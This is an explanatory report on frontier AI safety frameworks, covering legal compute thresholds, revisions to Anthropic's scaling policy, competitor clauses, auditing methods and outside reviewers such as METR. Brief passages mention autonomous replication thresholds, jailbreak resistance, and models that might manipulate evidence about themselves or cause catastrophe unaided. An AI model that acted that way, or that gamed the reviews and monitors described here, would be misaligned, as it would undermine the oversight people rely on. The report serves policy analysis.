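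| Legal line | 8 × 10^24 operations | 5 × 10^25 operations | 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: presumed systemic risk (10^25) | No | Yes | Yes |
| California and New York: frontier model (10^26) | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (10^26) | No | No | Yes |

The middle model resembles the ones Kaplan described. It would have to meet the EU's full requirements for systemic risk, but it would not count as a frontier model under California law, even if it were the most capable model in the world.

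Anthropic is probably still covered by California's law. "Most" implies that at least one model used more than 10^26 operations, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably did. But the law's main duties apply only to frontier models. It would require the company to have a framework and publish a report for its largest model, but not for a smaller one with almost the same abilities.

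Whether a model crosses a legal compute threshold can depend on which operations the law counts. California adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in pretraining and 2 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning totals 1.1 × 10^26 and exceeds the state's 10^26 threshold. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which California's definition doesn't mention. A developer that trained a small model on the answers of a much larger one might therefore report very different totals in the two jurisdictions.

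A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective every year. Anthropic's earlier example assumed that better algorithms triple what each unit of compute can achieve annually. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in September 2025, when California passed its law, took about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and will take 1.1 × 10^25 by September 2027. Soon afterwards it will fall below the EU's threshold as well. Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year, but the law would then cover more and more developers whose models are well behind the leaders.

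backslashN draws a broader conclusion, that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the monitored clusters provide, somebody could train it unobserved. This is a serious problem for rules meant to stop anyone anywhere from building such a model. It matters less for rules aimed at the leading companies, because finding a better method takes many experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

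Compute and spending may therefore work better for identifying companies than for identifying models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly took this approach, with higher tiers that depended on what a developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over 36 months, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Trahan (2026). But it still used 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, so a company that spent billions without ever training such a model would not have been covered. A simpler rule would require every developer that spends above a certain amount to test each of its major models, whatever their size.

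### Whether governments should fix the levels

Companies' capability levels are hard to compare because each company defines its own. A single scale set in law would make them comparable. It would also stop a company from loosening a threshold as its models approached it, and give courts a standard to enforce other than the company's own wording.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such a scale. Government agencies and national laboratories would define AI hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, test them against real incidents, and publish them within six months with the safeguards each level requires. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups similarly asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards because companies "cannot be trusted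 with setting the rules".

The proposed hazard levels follow the grades for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Regulators grade a nuclear facility largely by how much radioactive material it holds, which they can measure, and biologists assign containment levels to organisms they have already studied. A model's ability to guide a novice cannot be measured as directly, and a new model has not yet been studied.

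Opponents of fixed levels mostly argue that they would soon be out of date. In a statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance organization Fathom, said that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He favours a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Experience with tests supports part of this argument. A 2025 law that named OpenAI's laboratory troubleshooting test and its pass mark would now rely on a test that is nearly useless for telling new models apart.

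Tests go out of date much faster than descriptions of harm. A weapons threshold that specifies the kind of person, the budget and the number of deaths will mean much the same in 2030. A law could fix that description and let an agency choose the tests, replace them when models score near the maximum, and publish its reasons. The agency would need limits on its discretion, or it could weaken the threshold by choosing an easier standard of proof.

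A market of verifiers would still need a common definition of the levels. If verifiers applied each developer's own levels, the results would be no more comparable than they are now. Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient verifier, unless the government assigned one or held verifiers liable for their mistakes.

The more difficult objection is that the government may not be able to carry out the assessments. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on one blueprint for federal rules, warned that a requirement for government assessment is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. The agency would need enough staff and equipment to keep up with every major release. OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm Astra's Critical rating, even though it had full access to the model and knew it better than anyone else did.

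As a partial answer, the institute also suggested that a government team might test models faster and more independently than a new private industry could, since there are only about five frontier developers. That seems right for tests of cyberattack capability, but in biology more staff would not make the decisive test possible. A government that set a legal level for biological weapons would still have to decide who bears the burden of proof when results are unclear, and that choice would probably affect more releases than the exact wording of the level.

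## Revising a framework and checking that it is followed

Developers can rewrite their capability levels where the law lets them set their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Some changes reflected better tests, some were made after a level proved too hard to define, and others removed a commitment that had become costly. Outsiders often can't tell which reason applied, because a company learns most about a threshold as its models approach it, which is also when the threshold starts to cost the company money.

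### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigned each model a level, so a model that was dangerous in one field moved up a level as a whole. In October 2024, Anthropic began applying the levels only to safeguards and specified which safeguards each dangerous capability required.

The same revision demoted the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources and keep copies of itself running without human help, to a "checkpoint". Reaching it would previously have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards, but a checkpoint leads only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threat was, and now believed that a model at that level would not need ASL-3. The company could reasonably have learned this in a year, but outsiders had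 little evidence for it beyond the company's own statement.

Anthropic also listed its breaches of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, skipped some basic elicitation techniques, and replaced the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy. In one field, its tests were not designed to establish the required 6-fold safety buffer. Anthropic judged that these breaches posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The old three-month limit between tests, for instance, had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

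In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It said that dangerous capabilities do not fall into clear groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Fifty-two days later it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Under the old promise, it would probably have had to publish ASL-4 tests by then. A promise to define tests in advance stops a company from writing the rule after seeing the model, which is roughly what OpenAI had to do when Astra reached Critical.

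The largest change came in February 2026. Until then the policy had been, in Anthropic's words, "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most at the threshold for automated AI research:

| What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
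|---|---|
| Carry out ambitious research projects on security | Show that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | Show that no insider could do so either, including the chief executive |
| Examine its models' behaviour and inner workings systematically | Show that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, allowing for evidence they may have manipulated |
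| Get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders it rewards for reporting them | Make models very hard to jailbreak, even for well-staffed attackers |

A company can complete all the work listed in the left column and still be far from safe by the standard in the right column, which lists results to be proved.

The company sets out its detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and publicly grades its progress on them. The goals are not binding, but they can be checked. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached its jailbreak goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, although it had given itself only moderate odds of success. It reached the goal after comparing an automated system with the rewards programmes it had run between April and September.

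Anthropic then made four smaller revisions by July. These reworded the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons, and made clear that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it. They also gave new powers over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Another change narrowed internal access to fully unredacted risk reports, which now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with ordinary clearance. The July version was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

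### The collective-action argument

Anthropic defends the February split with an argument about what one company can achieve alone. It has four premises:

1. The risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. Society should therefore care about the total risk, not about one company's share of it.
3. If a careful developer pauses and careless ones don't, the careless ones set the pace. The careful one also loses its ability to do useful safety research.
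4. At the higher levels, some safeguards are beyond any single company.

Anthropic concludes that a company should promise only what it can deliver alone and press for the rest through example and lobbying.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second leaves out that one company's promises affect other companies. Anthropic credits its first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If strict promises spread that way, looser ones can too. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

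The argument depends most on its third premise, and Anthropic concedes that the situation this premise describes "has not yet arisen". How much a company loses by pausing depends on the length of the pause and the size of the company's lead. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. Two months later, Anthropic acted on this unilaterally. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that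 the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company can slow down by itself, at least for weeks. But the premise depends on a company being able to slow down for the year or more that the hardest safeguards might take, and it is unclear whether one could.

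Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top", but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because Anthropic draws others into a race for capability as well as safety, and its best safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a careful company that fell behind would lose influence but would also stop speeding up the field.

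To support the fourth premise, Anthropic cites RAND's finding that security level 5 is not currently possible. But its recommendations for novel weapons and automated research call for roughly level 4. One company may also be unable to reach level 4, but the RAND quotation doesn't show this.

In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, Karnofsky argues that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments, and specifically mentioned doing so if other developers weren't making similar ones. On this view, people who thought the commitments were binding had misread the policy. Karnofsky is right about the text, but withdrawing a public promise is embarrassing, and the prospect of embarrassment gave the promise much of its force. Anthropic itself says the old policy pushed it to build better filters.

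The argument is a good reason to make promises that depend on what rivals do, but a weaker reason for the current policy's lack of any promise to pause when rivals' behaviour is mixed.

### Clauses about competitors

All three leading developers let their rivals' behaviour affect their own safeguards.

| Clause | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it announces the change, stays more protective than the rival and judges that overall risk won't meaningfully rise |
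| Google DeepMind, marginal risk | Another available model is as capable and less well protected | The company may judge that its own release adds little risk |
| Anthropic, in the lead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a "highly capable" model | It must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Anthropic, careful rivals | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | It must match them, and delay if necessary |
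| Anthropic, better safeguard elsewhere | A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | It must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. It promises to delay in two cases, when it is well ahead of other companies or when every company is careful. In the most likely case, several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The policy then requires no delay, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

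Anthropic can then also argue from marginal risk. If it does, it must publish how its safeguards compare with its rivals', what benefits justify going ahead and what it has done to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must approve it. The company also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

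Clauses like OpenAI's can lower standards for everyone even if nobody breaks a rule. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and each receives 1,000 requests a year for help with a weapon. A's safeguards stop 99 percent of them and B's stop 95 percent, so 60 requests get through. Then company C releases an equally capable model that stops only 80 percent. A and B each confirm this, announce a change and relax their safeguards to 90 and 85 percent, which raises the number that get through from 60 to 250. Both are still stricter than C, and both can argue that attackers would use C's model anyway.

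A year later C goes bankrupt and shuts its model down. A and B now let through 250 dangerous requests between them, more than four times as many as before C arrived, and their clauses don't require them to restore the old standard. If another careless company appears, they can lower the standard further.

The condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise is weaker than it seems, because each company applies it only to its own change. If five companies each consider an increase below 10 percent negligible, and each in turn raises total risk by 9 percent, the total rises by 54 percent (1.09^5). A better clause would set minimum safeguards that apply whatever rivals do, give every relaxation an end date, and measure increases in risk from a fixed starting point.

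### How to audit a framework

An auditor needs to compare the written threshold, the test, the rating and the safeguard, because each can be defensible by itself even when two of them don't match. The auditor should first find the version of the framework that was in force on the day of the decision and compare it with the previous version.

| Compare | Ask | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold and new | Would the model have crossed the earlier version? | Google revised its biology alert between two models, so their results don't form a trend |
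| Threshold and test | Does the test measure the danger the threshold describes? | OpenAI uses biology tests as its indicator for chemical weapons too |
| Test and rating | Would someone else draw the same conclusion from the full results? | Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed |
| Rating and safeguard | Did the framework specify the safeguard before the rating? | OpenAI had no standard for Critical when it suspected Astra of reaching it |
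| Safeguard and practice | Was it switched on, everywhere, the whole time? | Anthropic's biology filters for contractors |

Only someone with access to the company's records can check the last row. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors. Comparing the policy with the published ratings would not have revealed this gap. Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report and downgraded the verdict it had given in February. Its policy requires it to track and report noteworthy departures from the practices described in a risk report.

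Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a difficult case for this procedure. An observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress can meet it. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that leading indicators showed acceleration by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

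METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, so the public statement was true, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

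Anthropic changed the rating within a day. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November the company amended the prospectus for its stock market listing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card was about a single model and the prospectus was about the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. Companies should publish safety ratings where people concerned with safety will look for them, and few of those people read amended prospectuses.

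An auditor would next ask which safeguards the rating triggers, which the policy's wording leaves unclear. The policy requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model, meaning a *model* that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic has said that the threshold is met and has not named any model that crosses it. Read literally, the review requirement and the promise to match careful rivals may not apply yet. Anthropic could clarify this in one sentence, and an auditor should ask it to do so.

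### Published grades

Outside groups have graded the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of independent experts grade companies in six areas, one of which is their safety frameworks. In its July 2025 index, Anthropic got a C+ overall and a C for its framework, OpenAI got a C for both, and Google DeepMind got a C− overall and a D+ for its framework.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a finer scale, scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved considerably without new ideas. Nearly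 all the companies failed to put a number on the risk they would accept or to say at what capability they would pause development.

Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. They are also based mostly on what a company has written down. A framework with a firm promise to pause scores better than one without, whether or not the company would keep the promise. Anthropic, for example, delayed a training run in November 2026 under a policy that no longer required it to. The 11 months without filters would not have lowered its score either. Grades can show a company which clauses its framework lacks, but checking whether it follows the existing ones requires someone with inside access.

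### Outside reviewers and their limits

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones, and explains how their abilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy also calls for outsiders to check about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

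When the policy requires a full outside review, the reviewer sees everything except what the law prevents Anthropic from sharing, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. The Trust must approve all reviewers, and they may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff.

The terms of METR's reviews changed quickly during the autumn of 2026. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report. METR had the broadest access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which also drew on extensive private data.

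| Arrangement | What reviewers saw | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1, September | The model and selected information | Review and edit it |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact it; Anthropic did neither |
| METR on research speed, November | The private report and extensive company data | Redact non-public information |
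| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, announced in October | Employee-like access for six people | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI, announced in November | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Giving METR more access did not always let the public see more. In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. The redactions also mean that outsiders have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR could at least say when its findings depended on redacted material, so readers know where the gaps are.

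Access to hidden evidence can still leave questions open. METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic compares its six embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. But METR has no regulator behind it that can order a company to stop, as bank examiners do. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, and says that a White House accord on superintelligence has called for similar steps across the industry. For now, each company chooses its own evaluators. OpenAI's first four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, so METR works inside both companies. This lets METR compare them better than anyone else can, but it also makes both companies depend on the judgement of one small organization that helped to devise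 this kind of policy.

OpenAI's right to request publication delays could matter most. Astra was released 27 days after the first public warning, so even a month's delay could keep an assessor's objection private until customers already had the model.
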